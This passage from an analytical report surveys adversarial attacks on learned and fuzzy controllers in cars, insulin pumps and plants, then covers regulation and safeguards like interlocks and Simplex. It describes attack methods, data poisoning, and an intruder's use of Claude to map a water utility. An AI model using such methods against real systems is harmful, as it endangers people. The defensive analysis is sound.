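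Tests with a real camera behind scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced errors in the distance estimate well above the normal fluctuation. The attacker needs time alone with the camera and approximate knowledge of its settings, but does not have to return. A mechanic who found the scratch would probably take it for wear. The experiment did not test whether the errors would make a car brake or steer, and a car that also had radar might have detected the disagreement between radar and camera.

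Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small research cars while they were driving. A neural network used images of the road to produce a point to steer towards, and a proportional controller turned that point into a steering command. In each run, the car drove normally for five seconds and under attack for eight. The table gives averages over ten runs on one of the two types of car, with steering in the car's own units.

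| Attack | Steering deviation | Rise in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the network's output | 0.72 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Alter the camera image by repeated search | 0.42 | 3,360% | 68.5% fall |
| Project false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 | None (6.5% fall) | 4.0% |
| Delay camera images | Below 0.1 | Moderate | 75.4% fall |
| Discard camera images | Below 0.1 | Moderate | 74.8% fall |

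The most effective way to steer the car was to replace the network's output, which would work just as well against a conventional steering program. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the car's software, and someone with that much access has little reason to craft a misleading image. Projecting lane lines is the only attack that doesn't need this access, because it requires just a projector beside the track.

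According to the settings that Nguyen and colleagues list, the image-altering attack began by randomly changing each pixel by up to about 22% of its full range. Its ten search steps could then adjust each pixel by only about another 2%. Most of the change was therefore random noise, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would respond to well-chosen changes. The large rise in processing time came from running the search on the car's own computer, so an attacker who prepared the images elsewhere would not cause it.

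### Full-size test vehicles

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching points between the images from two lenses. Many points on a striped fence look alike, so the software can match the wrong ones and miscalculate the distance.

The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team ran simulations and tested a real vehicle at a closed site. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, so replacing the network with a conventional algorithm would not remove it. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed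 out that such patterns also occur naturally, so the car could brake needlessly even without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates, and the study is due to appear in November 2026.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of software that maps the road as the car drives. The tests took place on closed roads in an industrial park. One researcher operated the car, another watched for pedestrians and held a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the attack equipment, which included a flashlight. Such tests need these precautions, which is one reason to expect few at full speed or in traffic.

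Both teams used real vehicles, but neither team names a driver-assistance product on sale or a robotaxi in service. The same is true of the other 2026 experiments described above. They show what mistakes current perception and planning methods can make, but not whether Waymo's or Tesla's present software would make them.

### Early demonstrations on commercial systems

Some older experiments used commercial products. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road made Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, steer a car into the lane for oncoming traffic. The car's unaltered software misread the stickers as lane markings and followed them.

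The same researchers also steered a Tesla Model S with a wireless gamepad, even when Autopilot was switched off. They first had to break into the car's computer through ordinary security flaws, which Tesla had apparently patched, according to The Register (2019). The stickers required no break-in. According to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, the researchers hoped that Tesla would teach the car to recognise oncoming lanes. Tesla replied that the researchers had changed the car's surroundings, and that the driver has to step in when Autopilot gets something wrong.

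That reply depends on the driver having enough time to react. In 2021, Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars. They designed a patch that looked like dirt on the road and tested it on 80 recorded driving scenes. The patch made the system leave its lane in 97.5% of the scenes, after about 0.9 seconds on average. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is shorter than a driver's reaction time. The attacked model came from a real product, but most of the tests used recordings and simulation. In the real car, the researchers fed the attack's effects into the software instead of laying a patch on a public road.

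*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. The researchers altered speed-limit signs without knowing how the car's sign-recognition software worked, and they report that the signs consistently fooled it in real driving conditions. Like the Tesla demonstration, this shows that a commercial product can be fooled, but not how many other cars would make the same mistake.

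### Altered signs and four cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from them with printed stickers. They didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they designed the stickers to fool two publicly available networks and hoped they would also fool the cars. They tested three attack methods with each network on five combinations of car and sign, which gave 30 tests, and repeated each test three times.

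| Attack method | Success against other research models, as first reported | Successful tests on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 tests succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The method with the best published result never worked, so success against research models was a poor guide to which method would fool a car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three methods because nobody had published the code. Under the original conditions, their versions did about as well as the published ones or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures.

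Part of the explanation may be that the cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time, independently at each one, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the attack works half the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

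The same memory makes a fake sign more dangerous, because the car has to be fooled only once. An attacker with ten chances, each with a 10% success rate, would fool the car at least once 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the four cars, so their low success rate should not be applied to fake ones.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, either, because no attack worked on the one car without it, while the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. Stickers designed on one network may not work on another that recognises signs by different features. Other parts of a car can also correct a detector's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that fooled a detector more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system.

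Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which is probably too high. To keep the cars anonymous, they counted all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of only four. If the untested brand is Toyota, the share falls to about 19%, and that still assumes that every car of a brand uses the same system. They also ran the tests at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the display, regardless of whether the car drove dangerously.

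Even with these limits, this test is better evidence about commercial cars than any number of tests on research models. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that altered signs can "easily deceive" the vision systems of such vehicles. That claim is too strong for the cars in this test, but calling them all safe would be equally wrong.

### Ordinary flaws in connected cars

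Many reports of hacked cars do not involve learned decisions. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes how two researchers opened doors and started engines over the internet in early 2026. They exploited flaws in the manufacturers' servers, including administrator passwords left in a web page's code. The flaws affected connected cars in whole regions, whereas a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. The manufacturers quickly fixed the flaws.

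*Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) found weaknesses in a Tesla's mobile-phone connection that could interfere with emergency assistance and updates. The car's core driving functions may not depend on that connection. Neither case shows whether anyone could mislead the software that steers or brakes.

### False glucose readings and altered insulin doses

An attacker can harm someone with an insulin pump by changing the dose directly or by falsifying the glucose readings from which software calculates it. Levy-Loboda and colleagues studied the first kind of attack in 2022. Using pump and glucose sensor records from 47 people with type 1 diabetes, they predicted how each person's glucose would respond if an attacker raised or lowered the doses. Nobody received a wrong dose. They then trained a program to detect the altered records, and it recognised overdoses more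 reliably than underdoses. The study assumed that the attacker could already change what the pump delivered, and the attack did not exploit a pump's decision logic.

In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues came closer to attacking a learned decision by feeding false readings to a neural network that predicts glucose levels. They showed that an attacker could insert such readings through a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between a glucose meter and an app. If the prediction is too high, the patient or the software may give too much insulin. The network was a research stand-in, so the experiment doesn't show how a commercial pump would respond. In 2025, members of the same group found that some patients' predictions were easier to corrupt than others'. A detector trained only on data from the less vulnerable patients missed fewer attacks.

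A toy example shows the kind of overdose that dose limits and alarms could help prevent. Suppose a controller aims for a glucose level of 110 mg/dl, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The patient's true level is 150, but a falsified sensor always reads 70 too high, so it shows 220. The controller gives 2.2 units instead of the correct 0.8, and the true level falls to 40, which is dangerously low.

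If a limit allows only one unit at a time, the first dose lowers the true level to 100. The sensor shows 170, so the controller gives another unit, and then a final 0.2. The patient still ends up at 40, but more slowly, which leaves more time to notice symptoms. An alarm set to sound at a reading of 70 stays silent because the sensor shows 110. A check for sudden jumps would catch the sensor error if it appeared all at once, but perhaps not if it grew over several hours. A finger-prick test would reveal the error in either case, if the patient had a reason to do one.

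Real pumps also account for insulin that is still working, and some stop delivery when they predict low glucose. But these checks usually depend on the same sensor, as they do in the MiniMed 780G. Tests on a current pump would be needed to show how much the checks would limit this kind of attack, and neither Levy-Loboda and colleagues nor Elnawawy and colleagues ran any.

Ordinary communication flaws in commercial pumps are better established. In 2019, Medtronic recalled some older MiniMed pumps because a person nearby could have sent them commands by radio. The FDA said at the time that it knew of no patients harmed this way. Such an attack would work whether the pump used PID control, fuzzy rules, a neural network or the patient's own settings.

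### Incidents outside research

The closest known case required no computer skills. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, and the cars stopped where they were until somebody removed the cones. This was deliberate, happened on public streets and exploited how the cars decide when to stop. But the cones were in plain sight, and stopping was a reasonable response to an unexpected object on the car. It is also unclear whether a neural network or a fixed rule made the decision to stop.

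None of the studies and press reports described here mentions another such case, or any real attack on the logic of a fuzzy controller or an insulin algorithm. But they do not amount to a systematic search of incident records. Such a search would include the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS includes researchers' exercises as well as real incidents, so an entry alone does not show that a criminal has used the technique.

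If neither collection held a case, that would be stronger evidence that no conspicuous attacks had occurred than that no subtle ones had. If several cars crashed at the same altered sign, investigators would probably find it. But someone can remove a sticker before anyone examines the road, and a doctor who saw only a pump's log might blame miscounted carbohydrates for harm caused by a false glucose reading.

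## Why does this attack surface get so little security attention?

This attack surface gets more attention than it used to. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published advice on AI in operational technology (OT). The same year, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), the main developer of the IEC 62443 security standards, warned that AI systems are open to "genuinely new forms of attack", including poisoned data. In autumn 2026, the US National Security Agency told owners of defence-related plants and networks that adding AI creates new attack surfaces, according to ExecutiveGov. In 2026, researchers also published many of the attacks described in earlier sections.

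Much of this attention goes to AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations cover three areas: basic cybersecurity, AI tools for defenders, and resilience during disruptions. Protecting the models inside controllers is not one of them.

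Older methods get even less attention. The December 2025 advice focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and readers can decide whether to apply it to other automation. ISA counts fuzzy logic among the AI techniques that engineers have used in control since the 1980s, but most of the attacks it lists, such as prompt injection, apply only to learned or generative systems. Fuzzy rules and evolved settings are therefore almost completely neglected, and neural controllers are partly neglected. The cameras in cars are hardly neglected, because researchers have attacked them for years.

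### Separate research fields

One explanation is that control engineers, fuzzy-systems researchers and security researchers publish separately and test for different things. The papers in earlier sections fit this explanation. Ganji and Pourgholi designed a fuzzy insulin controller to withstand the worst possible meal, but assumed that it always had the true glucose level. On the security side, the experiments attacking simulated robots and the F-16 had no conventional controller for comparison, which a control engineer would probably have wanted.

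This evidence is indirect, and counting citations between the fields would be a better test. There are also exceptions. Work on secure estimation in 2012 already assumed an attacker who controls some of the sensors, and Burbano and colleagues presented their attack on PID controllers at a leading security conference. The two fields overlap on conventional control and neural networks, but much less on fuzzy rules.

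Researchers also can't experiment freely on working plants. Few owners would let them make a cement kiln oscillate, because it would ruin a lot of clinker. This only partly explains the lack of attention, though, because many experiments don't need a working plant. The Singapore University of Technology and Design has run a small water-treatment plant for security research since 2015. Researchers could also attack the Yokkaichi controller in the simulator used to train it. Anyone who has the rules of a three-input fuzzy controller can test it thoroughly on a laptop, although outsiders usually don't have them.

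### Components that appear on no list

Vendors have little reason to publish their rules, because competitors could copy them. Even the type of algorithm can be hard to find out, as with the MiniMed 780G pump. The ten greenhouse vendors in Vakhnovskyi's survey had only one published vulnerability among them.

Plant owners may also not know which of their controllers use fuzzy rules or neural networks. A cement company that bought a fuzzy system in the 1990s bought it as "kiln control" and probably still lists it that way in its records. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial controllers, recommends an inventory of every device that includes its firmware version, software, user accounts, privileges and configuration. Even that inventory might not show whether a device uses PID, fuzzy rules or a neural network.

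CISA advises owners to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. The list could include a neural-network library without showing what the network controls or which data trained it.

Vulnerability databases have a similar gap. Suppose a researcher finds that the toy fuzzy heater responds more than twice as strongly to a false reading when the room is cold as when it is warm. The software is working as designed, so the researcher has no faulty line of code to report and no obvious patch. The main public database, CVE, records flaws in particular products, and an operator who checks an inventory against it would not learn about this weakness.

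CVE can include such entries, though. CVE-2019-20634 concerns a Proofpoint e-mail filter that revealed its scores in message headers. An attacker could collect the scores, train a copy of the filter and use the copy to write messages that would get through. CWE, a companion catalogue of weakness types, has an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. The databases can cover bad decisions as well as bad code, but someone has to look for the problem and report it.

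### Long service lives and few incidents

Researchers first described adversarial examples for deep neural networks in 2013, long after engineers had designed many of the fuzzy systems still in use. OT equipment stays in service so long that many owners have had nothing prompt them to reconsider it. Recent products also get little scrutiny, which the age of equipment can't explain. Yokogawa, for example, began selling its reinforcement-learning service in 2023, when researchers already knew well that learned controllers could be attacked.

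The lack of incidents applies to both old and new systems. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. A plant manager with a limited budget can point to many ordinary break-ins but no confirmed attack on the logic of a fuzzy or neural plant controller, and few people will pay to prevent something that has never visibly happened.

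This reasoning is partly circular, because nobody will count an attack that looks like a worn valve. The same could be said of any threat that leaves no trace, so this is a reason to look harder, not to assume that such attacks are common. The lack of incidents and the missing labels are the best-supported explanations for the low attention. Both affect what owners see when they decide where to spend money, regardless of what researchers publish.

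### What the safety and security standards require

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety functions, such as a trip that shuts off the heat when the chemical tank gets too hot. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a trip that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, and SIL 4 up to one in 10,000. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition lists AI as not recommended above SIL 1 and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A designer can still use AI above SIL 1 if they justify the choice. The entry is headed "artificial intelligence – fault correction", so applying it to a neural controller is an interpretation.

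Keeping AI out of the trip is sensible, but the neural controller that runs the tank may then never undergo the strictest assessment. If the trip can handle every dangerous failure, the designer need not claim any SIL for the controller. An attacker could then ruin the product or wear out the valve without causing any failure that the safety assessment covers. IEC 61508 does call for analysing security threats where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but the standard is meant to prevent dangerous failures, not commercial damage.

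Newer documents deal with AI more directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements. A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says one part covers all types of AI technology, which could include fuzzy rules, and how security threats can affect safety. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

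Railways are keeping the older division between safety-critical areas and others. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the software standard that would give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

IEC 62443 covers attacks on industrial systems as well as failures, but its requirements only partly protect the model. It requires a control system to protect its software and stored information against unauthorised changes, which would include changes to a network's weights or a fuzzy controller's rules. It also requires checks on the form and content of inputs that affect control. Such a check should reject a room temperature of 900°C, but a reading 2 degrees too warm would pass, and that error can cut the fuzzy heater's power sharply.

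In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, Thermos (2026) calls the standards a practical foundation but says that AI functions also need tests with manipulated inputs, corrupted data and altered models. He argues that a system can meet important security requirements and still give unsafe advice. Thermos writes for Palindrome Technologies, a security company that may gain from more testing, but the heater example supports his point.

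### Whether fuzzy rules count as AI in EU law

The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The essential condition is that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains this condition in some detail but never mentions fuzzy logic.

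Mamdani and Assilian's steam-engine controller is hard to classify under the Act. The Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and people wrote every rule in that controller. But the Act includes systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded, and the controller did this when it blended an operator's rules to handle situations that no single rule described.

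The guidelines do not settle the question. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, which would seem to include MYCIN, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Two commentaries criticized the February 2025 version. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) found the guidelines unclear.

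The table applies the guidelines to the methods described in earlier sections. These are inferences, because the Commission doesn't discuss any of these controllers.

| Component | Reason to count it as AI | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Neural or reinforcement-learning controller | Learns from data or experience | None in most cases |
| Fuzzy rules fitted to data, such as ANFIS | Learns from data | Few, unless a very simple statistical rule performs as well |
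| Handwritten fuzzy rules | Draws conclusions from expert knowledge | People wrote every rule |
| PID gains from an evolutionary search | Guidelines list search and optimisation among AI techniques | Finished controller is a fixed formula, and guidelines exclude some established optimisation methods |
| Neural network that speeds up a physics simulation | Learns from data | Guidelines exclude some learned models that only speed up existing simulations |

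The last row could matter for the heat-exchanger neural networks that Roy and colleagues attacked, because such networks can replace a detailed simulation. The exclusion fits best where a learned model supports an established physics model, and is harder to justify if the network's prediction goes straight to a controller. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

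### High-risk duties and their postponement

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, because its main requirements apply only to those it classes as high-risk. For these, Article 15 covers most of the attacks described in earlier sections. A high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, its maker must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify how large a false reading a controller must withstand, so that is left to technical standards and the maker's own assessment.

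However, many industrial controllers may not be high-risk. A system can qualify as a safety component of a product, or of road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the definition to exclude systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation or automation. These systems still qualify if their failure would endanger health or safety.

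A kiln optimiser sold to save fuel may therefore or may not count as a safety component. If separate interlocks catch every dangerous failure, its maker can argue that it does not, in which case Article 15 would not apply. An attacker could still waste fuel or spoil clinker.

The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a product or serves as its safety component, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The EU cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance.

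Older equipment may stay exempt for longer. The Commission's guidelines mention a "grandfathering" clause under which the high-risk duties apply to systems on the market before August 2026 only after a significant change in their design. The guidelines were written before the postponement. Because industrial equipment lasts so long, some controllers could remain exempt well into the 2030s.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery will be handled separately, with the Commission required to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, rule-makers must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they regulate AI safety components.

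The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover some controllers that the AI Act does not, because it applies to most connected products whether or not they contain AI. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. It requires manufacturers to handle exploitable vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether a fuzzy rule that responds too strongly would count as one.

The neglect is decades older than these laws, so none of them caused it. But the original August 2026 deadline would have made some manufacturers examine manipulated inputs and data, and they now have at least another 16 months to do so.

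### Medical devices and automated vehicles

US cybersecurity law for medical devices applies regardless of the type of algorithm. Since 2023, makers of connected devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats makers should address. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignores it can expect questions during the review. The agency can also approve planned changes to a model in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new review for each update. This makes it more important to secure the retraining process. These rules clearly cover a flaw in an insulin pump's radio link. It's less clear that they cover a false but plausible glucose reading, because the maker's own threat analysis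 would have to include it.

For vehicles, UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States has no equivalent rule. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, federal cybersecurity advice is voluntary, and regulators rely heavily on crash reports and recalls. The EU's AI Act applies to cars mainly through separate vehicle legislation. Among international standards, ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a working system misreads its surroundings. A sticker that someone puts on the road to mislead Autopilot fits neither standard neatly, because it is a deliberate attack that doesn't involve breaking into the car.

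### The case for giving it low priority

Owners have a good argument for spending their money elsewhere. Someone who can falsify readings on a plant's network can often send commands there too. For example, an intruder on Vakhnovskyi's poorly protected greenhouse networks could simply stop the pump. Direct tampering also worked better than altered camera images on Nguyen and colleagues' research cars.

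Suppose an intruder needs two days to learn to command a valve directly and 20 days to learn to mislead the neural controller that operates it. If the owner spends money to raise the 20 days to 40, a sensible intruder will still choose the direct route and need only two. The owner would have done better to spend that money on making the direct route harder.

Evidence from ordinary IT supports this. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) argued that adversarial machine learning researchers often assume far more mathematical effort than criminals make. They examined fake login pages that had got past a commercial machine-learning detector and found that the criminals had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

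Known attacks on industrial systems are simple. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for a security vendor, as saying that much of what his field has seen in operational technology (OT) "does not require anything particularly novel." The main weaknesses remain equipment exposed to the internet, weak passwords and networks without internal barriers. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that many industrial sites have hardly any protection at all.

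Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told Food Engineering that anyone who follows the existing IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". The standards divide a plant into zones and allow only approved communication between them. The barriers between zones therefore block any connection between the AI and the outside world that nobody has approved.

This contrasts with ISA's own paper, which says that AI has no well-established assurance regime. The two views are partly compatible, because Reynolds was talking about who can communicate with the AI, while much of ISA's concern is whether the AI behaves correctly. Reynolds's priorities are surely right for a plant with weak passwords and exposed controllers. Fixing those problems also protects a neural controller from many people who might try to mislead it.

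### What the argument leaves out

Network barriers can't stop an attacker who manipulates what a system's sensors detect without entering the network, such as a driver who triggers a backdoored cruise control from the car ahead or a person who projects a pattern onto a vehicle. This objection to relying on network barriers is strongest for cars and drones, and much weaker for a fenced chemical plant.

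An attacker who controls one wireless sensor may have no way to command the valve, and in such cases a false reading is the easier attack. For example, Elnawawy and colleagues' attack on the link between a glucose meter and an app altered readings without giving the attacker control of a pump.

Zoning also has to leave an approved connection open for updates if a plant buys a learned controller. A digital signature proves who sent an update, but not whether its training data was poisoned. Once installed, a poisoned controller may need no contact with the outside. However, Burbano and colleagues did not test whether poisoned data would get past a manufacturer's checks, so it is unclear how often this route would work.

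Direct commands are also easy to notice. If a pump stops, an operator will probably restart it within minutes or hours, but a controller that has gradually learned bad settings can waste energy for months. Some attackers care a great deal about staying hidden. Stuxnet could already control the centrifuges, but it also replayed normal readings so that operators wouldn't see what was happening. It did this without exploiting any learned component, so misleading a model is only one way to hide an attack.

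The phishing study is less reassuring than its title suggests, because the criminals who blurred logos defeated a learned model without using any mathematics. Some attacks on industrial models are also simple to mount. Roy and colleagues' evolutionary search, for example, only had to query the networks. Real attackers may therefore be able to mislead a controller by trial and error, without computing a gradient.

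It is therefore reasonable for most process plant operators to give this attack surface low priority, at least until they have blocked the easier ways to attack their plants. It is less reasonable for makers of vehicles that steer by camera, suppliers that send one model to many sites, and any owner with reason to fear a patient, well-funded attacker.

### What intruders were doing in 2026

The threat to industrial systems seems to be growing, though most of the figures come from companies that sell protection. Dragos, one such vendor, reported in 2026 that several groups were mapping control loops, or working out which sensors and commands govern a physical process. According to TechTarget, the intruders had also manipulated engineers' workstations and copied configuration files and alarm data. Dragos believes these groups have orders to prepare for action, but outsiders can't check this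 judgement about their motives.

Analysts disagree about how far this will go. Harrington thinks that organised criminals want money and have little interest in hurting people. Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner is more worried about politically motivated attackers, because AI can help them learn about control loops from public documents.

Dragos says that in January 2026, after breaking into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico, an intruder used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network. Alspach reports that the model identified an industrial gateway and a management platform for industrial equipment. The AI helped the intruder find a way towards a control system, but the account describes no attempt to mislead a controller into making wrong decisions.

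Language models could still weaken the argument for giving these systems low priority, because they make expertise cheaper. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there may be only a dozen examples of some industrial systems in the world. In the past, few attackers would have bothered to study one. He now puts the cost at "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. That figure is rough and comes from someone with security services to sell, but a drop in cost is plausible. Old fuzzy controllers have depended partly on obscurity for their security, and a language model could easily analyse their readable rules.

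Mapping a control loop helps an attacker mislead the controller, but it helps just as much with sending harmful commands directly. The Dragos report is therefore much better evidence of a growing risk of physical attacks in general than of attacks on learned or fuzzy decisions. In some products, though, the configuration file includes the fuzzy rules or PID gains, so an intruder who copied it could already have them without looking for them.

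## What limits the damage?

The most dependable safeguards would still work if every command from the learned controller were wrong. A second learned model that monitors the first is the least dependable safeguard, because an attacker may be able to cause errors in both.

### Physical limits and safety interlocks

The simplest safeguard is equipment that lacks the power to do much harm. The fuzzy heater needs 30% of its power to keep the room at the set temperature and another 2.5 percentage points for each degree above it. An attacker who keeps the heater at full power, by whatever method, makes the room 28 degrees too warm. With a heater half as powerful, the same attack makes it only 8 degrees too warm. Nobody can change this limit over a network, but the smaller heater warms the room more slowly on a cold morning.

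A safety interlock allows the controller more power but cuts it off at a fixed limit. Suppose the chemical tank has a second thermometer with its own relay, which opens an emergency cooling valve when the tank is 15 degrees too warm. The relay takes no input from the neural controller, so it works even if the controller has bad weights, a backdoor or a false reading. To defeat the interlock, an attacker would also have to falsify the second thermometer's reading or tamper with the relay.

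Interlocks that run as software are easier for an attacker to reach than a thermal fuse, which has no software to infect. In 2017, intruders put malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down, apparently because of a mistake in the attack, and investigators then found the malware.

An interlock also does nothing until the process reaches its bound. The relay would not trip if an attacker held a tank 10 degrees too warm, or if a valve wore out from constant movement. Lowering the bound to 5 degrees would catch more of these problems, but it would also stop the process more often for harmless reasons, and an attacker could trigger those stops on purpose.

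### Caps on commands and gains

Engineers can also limit how fast a command changes. Suppose the tank's thermometer suddenly reads 10 degrees too low. The simple controller, whose strength is 0.6, adds 6 units of heat, and one step later the tank is 6 degrees too warm. If the command can change by only 0.2 units per step, the tank takes seven steps to get that warm. The limit doesn't remove the error, but it gives an operator or an interlock six more steps to respond.

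A cap that is too tight can make a sound controller fail. If a real disturbance makes the same tank 5 degrees too warm, the controller needs 3 units of cooling at once, but the cap allows only 0.2 at first. The cooling builds up slowly and then takes too long to stop, so the tank swings to 6.4 degrees below its target and then to 10 degrees above it. Engineers therefore have to test a cap with the whole control loop.

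For a controller that keeps learning, a fixed range for its gains is more useful than a cap on how fast they change. In the retraining attack on the tank, the gain never rose by as much as 5% in a day, so a daily cap of 5% would not have stopped the attack. If fixed code outside the learning system keeps the gain between 0.4 and 1.4, every deviation shrinks by at least 30% per step, whatever the system learns.

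This guarantee holds only if the readings are accurate and the process doesn't change. If the reaction drifts until an uncontrolled deviation grows by 50% per step, a gain of 0.4 no longer stabilizes the tank, and the engineers have to recalculate the range.

### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller run a machine while a simpler one is ready to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of such designs, describes the architecture as a complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module that chooses between their commands. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which can be a neural network.

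The first step is to work out from which temperatures the backup can still recover. Suppose the tank bursts at 30 degrees above its target, and its equipment can heat or cool it by at most 2 degrees per step. At 20 degrees above target, the reaction adds 2 degrees per step, so full cooling only just holds the temperature. At 25 degrees above target, the reaction adds 2.5 degrees per step and the backup can remove only 2, so the tank will burst even though it is still below its 30-degree limit. In the terms of *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), this state is admissible but not recoverable.

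The engineers then decide when to switch. The worst the neural controller can do in one step is apply full heating. From 16 degrees, that takes the tank to 1.1 × 16 + 2 = 19.6 degrees, which is just recoverable, but from 17 degrees the tank reaches 20.7, which is too hot to recover. The decision module should therefore switch at 16 degrees.

This calculation finds every state the process could reach in one step. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists two other methods. The decision module can simulate the proposed command for one step, or the engineers can shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change.

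The decision module checks the tank's temperature at every step. Below 16 degrees, it passes on the neural controller's command. At 16 degrees or more, the backup applies full cooling until the tank is well inside the recoverable region, when the neural controller takes over again. Some aircraft use this kind of system to avoid hitting the ground. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

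This protection works only while the backup and the decision module keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A crash of the shared operating system could therefore disable the protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a version designed to defend against malware, in which the backup and the decision module run on a separate chip, so an attacker who infects the complex controller doesn't automatically control the backup.

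### Two controllers with one false sensor

Putting the two controllers on separate chips doesn't help if both depend on the same false sensor reading. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design in which both controllers receive all the necessary sensor data.

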